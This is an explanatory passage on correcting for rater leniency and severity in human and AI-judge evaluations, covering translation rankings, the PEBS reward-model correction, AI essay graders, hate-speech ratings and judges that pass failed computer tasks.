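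Knowles then removed some of the translations from the real data and recalculated the z-scores. If the z-scores corrected only for differences between annotators, the remaining systems should have stayed in the same order. The table shows the number of language pairs in which the order changed.

| Translations removed | Separate sentences | Sentences in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
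| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of the changes were swaps between systems of similar quality, but some were more serious. In 2020, one Chinese-to-English system was significantly better than all the others. It lost that clear lead when Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations, even though the system's own scores stayed the same.

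In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) later measured how much standardising helps. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and used them to simulate repeated evaluations. They then calculated the chance that a second evaluation would agree with every significant difference found in the first. For English to German, this chance roughly doubled when the same person rated every system's translation of a document.

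Z-scores made the rankings more stable too, but often only slightly when the work was already well divided among raters. They helped most when some raters did far more work than others or when raters saw different mixes of systems. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend them only weakly. They also acknowledge that a method can make rankings more repeatable but less accurate.

Raters can differ in strictness even when the work is divided evenly. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators each judged about the same number of segments from each system, so their average scores should have been similar. But their averages ranged up to 20% either side of the mean for English to German and 30% for Chinese to English.

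Standardising each rater's scores can't fix an error that the raters share. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that a human translation, which should ideally have come first, came last in crowd workers' ratings, whether they only read the translations or also heard them. If the workers were wrong about it, adjusting for individual raters would not have corrected the result.

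WMT now relies more on professionals who mark specific errors, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). This leaves less room for personal habits in using a 100-point scale. But leniency remained in the data that Riley and colleagues collected with a similar method, where one translator could call an error minor and another could call it major.

### Why raters need some of the same work

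When raters score some of the same answers, a developer can separate a rater's habits from the quality of the work. If both raters in the table also score answer E, and the lenient one gives it a 6 and the strict one a 3, the developer can subtract the three-point gap from the lenient rater's other scores. A and B then get 2 and 3, while C and D keep their 4 and 5, so all four are in the right order.

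With real raters, one shared answer is too few to estimate the gap in leniency between two of them, because each score includes some random error. If that error has a standard deviation of one point, a gap estimated from n shared answers has an error with a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is 1.41 points for one answer, 0.45 for ten and 0.20 for fifty.

Two raters can be compared without rating the same items if other raters link them. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues had 11,143 people rate 50,070 social media comments this way. Each person rated 20 comments that a few others also rated, and six (23% of their work) from a small reference set that ran from supportive to genocidal. This design linked all the raters and ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

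Knowles suggested giving every annotator the same calibration set, and WMT did so in 2022. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that annotators used the 100-point scale very differently even on identical translations. Translation quality could not explain these differences, so they were much better evidence of leniency and severity than differences between annotators' ordinary averages.

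Corrections based on a calibration set can still be wrong if the set differs from the rest of the work, since a rater's strictness may depend on the material. There is some reason to worry about this, because the leniency of Borman's students changed from one job to another. A developer should therefore choose shared answers from every topic and level of quality in the project. The hidden check items that many projects already use could serve as shared answers. If experts have scored these items independently, comparing the raters' scores with the experts' will also show any leniency common to the whole pool.

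### A more cautious correction for each rater

Someone who has rated only six answers may have a high average by luck. PEBS, a method that Raj presented in a workshop paper, therefore corrects a rater less when there are fewer ratings to go on. It starts from the line for each rater described earlier, which uses a slope and an offset to turn a reward model's output into a score. It then pulls the slope and the offset towards the average for all raters. For the offset, the formula is

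adjusted offset = w × rater's own offset + (1 − w) × average offset

w = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

where τ² is the variance of offsets between raters, σ² is the variance of individual scores around the line, and n is the number of ratings. In PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings described earlier, τ² is about 116 and σ² about 552. The weight w is then 0.56 for a rater with six ratings and 0.97 for one with 144, the most in the data. If both raters' offsets are 20 points above average, PEBS keeps about 11 points of the difference for the first rater and 19 for the second.

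Raj tested how well the method predicted new scores from 1,394 PRISM participants. The table gives the square root of the average squared error, on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for everyone, and most of that gain came simply from fitting a separate line for each person. The reduction was 7.55% when Raj used each person's earlier ratings to predict their later ones, and 5.88% when the ratings to be predicted came from a conversation that wasn't used in the fitting. PEBS did worse than the common line with only three ratings per person, and needed at least five to do better.

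Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from the offset appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs so that they contained no information about the answers, because each person's offset here is their average score. Most of the benefit therefore came from a cautious version of subtracting each rater's average, which has the same weakness as the plain version when raters see work of different quality.

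On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, correcting both the offset and the slope reduced the error by 9.66%, but correcting either one alone increased it. This result is harder to explain, because in Raj's formula for predicting the gain, the benefits of the two corrections are separate and add up, so neither correction should increase the error on its own.

PEBS didn't change how often the reward model picked the answer that a person preferred. This accuracy was 0.6834 before and after the correction, because a line with a positive slope can shift, stretch or squeeze a rater's predicted scores but can't change their order. (One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, which made no difference to the result.) PEBS therefore can't help a developer choose the best of several answers for one person.

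Correcting the ratings can change how confident the reward model is. The average Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7%, though the loss on a typical pair hardly changed. Raj links the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But a rater's offset cancels out when the same person judges both answers, so the improvement should have come from the slopes.

### Where the correction failed, and a test in training

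PEBS gave worse results on some language models. Raj tested it by treating the five kinds of score in HelpSteer2, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters, and training several reward models to predict coherence alone. PEBS reduced the error in coherence scores by 42% with Phi-3 but more than doubled it with Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. The result for a Mistral model was inconclusive.

The two models that failed gave nearly the same predicted score to every answer. That might explain the failure, because a slope is hard to estimate when the predictions barely vary, but Raj doesn't claim to have shown the cause. The test also used five kinds of score in place of five people, which is a poor substitute. With real raters from PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error for all three reward models tested.

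Raj also ran a small reinforcement-learning test, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of 1 from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. Raj describes the test very briefly, so it is hard to tell why the correction helped. As shown earlier, a lower slope acts like a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting point, and that alone might have prevented the collapse. Running the uncorrected reward with a larger β would test this explanation.

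In another experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel pairs of answers and trained new policies on them. The policies' accuracy at predicting the preferences of people left out of training rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. Here too, the correction may not have caused the improvement, because it doesn't change which of two answers gets the higher reward from a given rater. Relabelling with the uncorrected reward model might have worked as well.

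### When a strict rater may be right

All these methods treat a rater's unusual level or spread of scores as something to remove. Suppose two annotators score the same four answers, one of which explains how to mix dangerous chemicals. The first annotator gives that answer a 1 and the others a 5. The second gives it a 4 and the others a 5. The first strongly objects to the dangerous answer and the second has only a mild reservation, but dividing by the spread erases this difference, so both annotators have z-scores of −1.73 for the dangerous answer and 0.58 for each of the others.

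The scores are still worth correcting. Without a correction, an answer's score depends partly on who rated it rather than only on its quality, which can mislead the reward model. Strict raters may also have too much influence. In the translation ratings that Riley and colleagues studied, scores count errors, so strict raters produce larger numbers and can dominate the average.

The argument against correcting for strictness is that strict raters may notice more errors. Riley and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to raters who find more errors, on the theory that experts often miss errors but rarely invent them. The method did little to make the rankings more stable, but stable rankings aren't necessarily accurate, so the theory could still be right. The three severe raters of OpenAI's summaries, described earlier, may also have been careful readers.

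A strict rater may also have different values. Two people can understand a medical answer equally well but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM's slopes to differences in values rather than noise, although a stable habit of using extreme scores could look much the same. PEBS pulls people with few ratings furthest towards the average. If minority groups are overrepresented among these people, the method will weaken those groups' views most, and Raj recommends checking for this.

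Kennedy and colleagues take a middle position. They call a rater's severity a "perspective", and point out that raters with different perspectives should give the same comment different scores. They estimate each comment's score after allowing for severity, but also give the rater's severity to the model that predicts the labels, so it can predict how a strict or a lenient person would label a comment. A developer still has to choose whose strictness to apply, but does so openly instead of leaving it to a formula.

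Three kinds of data could help a developer work out why an annotator is strict about safety.

| Check | If the annotator uses low numbers for everything | If the annotator notices more dangers | If the annotator accepts less risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for harmless, correct answers | Low | Normal | Normal |
| Planted dangers found | About as many as others | More than others | About as many as others |
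| Gap with others after all see the same list of dangers | Remains | Shrinks | Remains |

These are predictions, not findings, and one person may be strict for more than one reason. The predictions would still help the developer choose a remedy. Correcting the scores is reasonable if the annotator uses low numbers for everything. If the annotator notices more than the others do, the developer should recheck the others' scores. If the annotator accepts less risk, the developer can't settle the disagreement with statistics and needs a policy on how much risk the model may take.

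If the scores for all answers to a prompt are too high or too low by the same amount, the error cancels out in training that compares those answers, whatever its cause. But it matters a great deal if the developer uses a cut-off score to decide which answers are safe enough for the model to imitate.

### How AI judges compare with people

A single AI judge could score a whole dataset, which would eliminate differences between raters, but its severity could still depend on the kind of work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) show how to measure this against human ratings. They asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the same ten questions about social media comments that Kennedy's raters had answered. They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings.

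In this study, "severity" means reluctance to call a comment hateful, so a rater with low severity flags comments readily. The nine models differed in severity, but all flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Across a larger set of 33 models, severity rose with general capability, so more capable models tended to flag less (r = 0.52, or about 27% of the variation in severity). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest this could be due to changes in training, more models that reason before answering, or better judgement of subtle cases.

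Subtracting a single number from each model's scores wouldn't make them match people's ratings, because the models' severity varied with the question and with the group a comment targeted. The models were especially likely to label a comment "hate speech" but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

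The order of the questions also mattered. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose more hateful labels. The study used comments written by people, so it doesn't show how these models would judge AI answers.

### A pre-registered test on essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on severity and halo in AI judges. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Twelve AI judges scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian university entrance exam from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. Each judge scored each essay at least three times.

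On the Brazilian essays, the twelve AI judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human scores to 30 points above. Only Llama 3.3 70B was more lenient than the human graders. But every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by that correlation would have missed most of the difference in severity.

Two trained people graded every English essay, and their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The gap between the strictest and most lenient AI judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation for the AI judges was still 8 to 15 times as large.

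The AI judges' severity also changed with the task. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient judge of the Brazilian essays, but it scored the English ones lower than the trained graders did, by 19% of the scale. On average, all the AI judges were stricter than people on the English essays. As with human raters, this comparison alone can't show whether the AI judges were too harsh or the people too generous.

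It is less clear whether AI judges show more halo than trained people, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open. The planned comparison suggested that they do, but it used Brazilian essays for the judges and English essays for the people. Sunkavalli then had the judges score separate qualities of the same English essays, and none showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. The estimates also depend on which raters the statistical model includes. Those for the same human raters rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the model also included the AI judges.

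Scoring each quality in a separate request cut the judges' halo by about half, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Separate requests give AI judges a practical advantage over human annotators, who can't forget their first impression of an answer between questions.

### Can developers correct an AI judge?

Sunkavalli also tested subtracting the average gap between a judge's scores and people's scores on 100 human-scored essays. This reduced the typical error on other Brazilian essays from 191 points to 160. Using only ten essays reduced it to 167. A correction that also adjusted the slope reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because the judges disagreed with people about particular essays as well as about the overall level of scores.

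This matters whenever a developer sets a pass mark. With one strict judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Correcting the judge's average cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed even though their human scores were too low. About a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result by the human standard.

Averaging several scores from the same AI judge doesn't solve the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of that judge's rating. Most of the judges' scores were already highly consistent with a single attempt.

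An AI judge can also become more lenient or stricter when its model is updated. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average score, by between 19 and 133 points. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. If a developer scored older answers with one version and newer answers with the next, the reward model could go wrong just as it could when human raters' strictness drifts. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, while the smallest needed about 100.

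A developer who uses only one version of the judge avoids this. Any severity that applies equally to every answer to a prompt then cancels out, but the judge's errors about particular answers remain, and they seem to differ from people's errors.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied such errors in the ratings that eight people and 17 fairly small AI judges gave to 1,600 news summaries. After allowing for severity, they estimated each summary's quality once from the human ratings and once from the AI ratings. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. When they used only the larger AI judges and the human experts, the rank correlation was 0.69.

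Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each summary's qualities differed from the Rasch model's predictions, as a sign of which cases were hard to judge. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI judges were only weakly correlated (0.15). The AI judges had particular trouble judging consistency with the source, while people had more trouble judging coherence. Cong and colleagues suggest sending human reviewers the cases that are likely to be hard for AI but easy for people. Their study can't show which group was more lenient, because they fitted a separate model to each group.

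### Judges that approve too readily

AI judges that are strict about essays may still be lenient about other work. *OSReward* found that AI judges checking computer tasks erred mainly by passing failed attempts. This may be because a judge has to find evidence of failure and passes the attempt if it overlooks that evidence, whereas the faults of a badly written essay are visible in the text.

Correcting a pass rate is easy if a developer knows how often the judge passes failures. Suppose the judge passes every success and a share f of the failures. Then

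true success rate = (share passed − f) / (1 − f)

If the judge passes 70% of attempts and f is 25%, the true success rate is 60%. The developer can use this figure to compare two models fairly if f is the same for both.

The formula doesn't show which attempts deserved to pass. Of 100 attempts, the judge passes 70, including 10 failures that earn the same reward as the 60 real successes. To separate them, the developer needs people or automatic tests to check the passed attempts individually.
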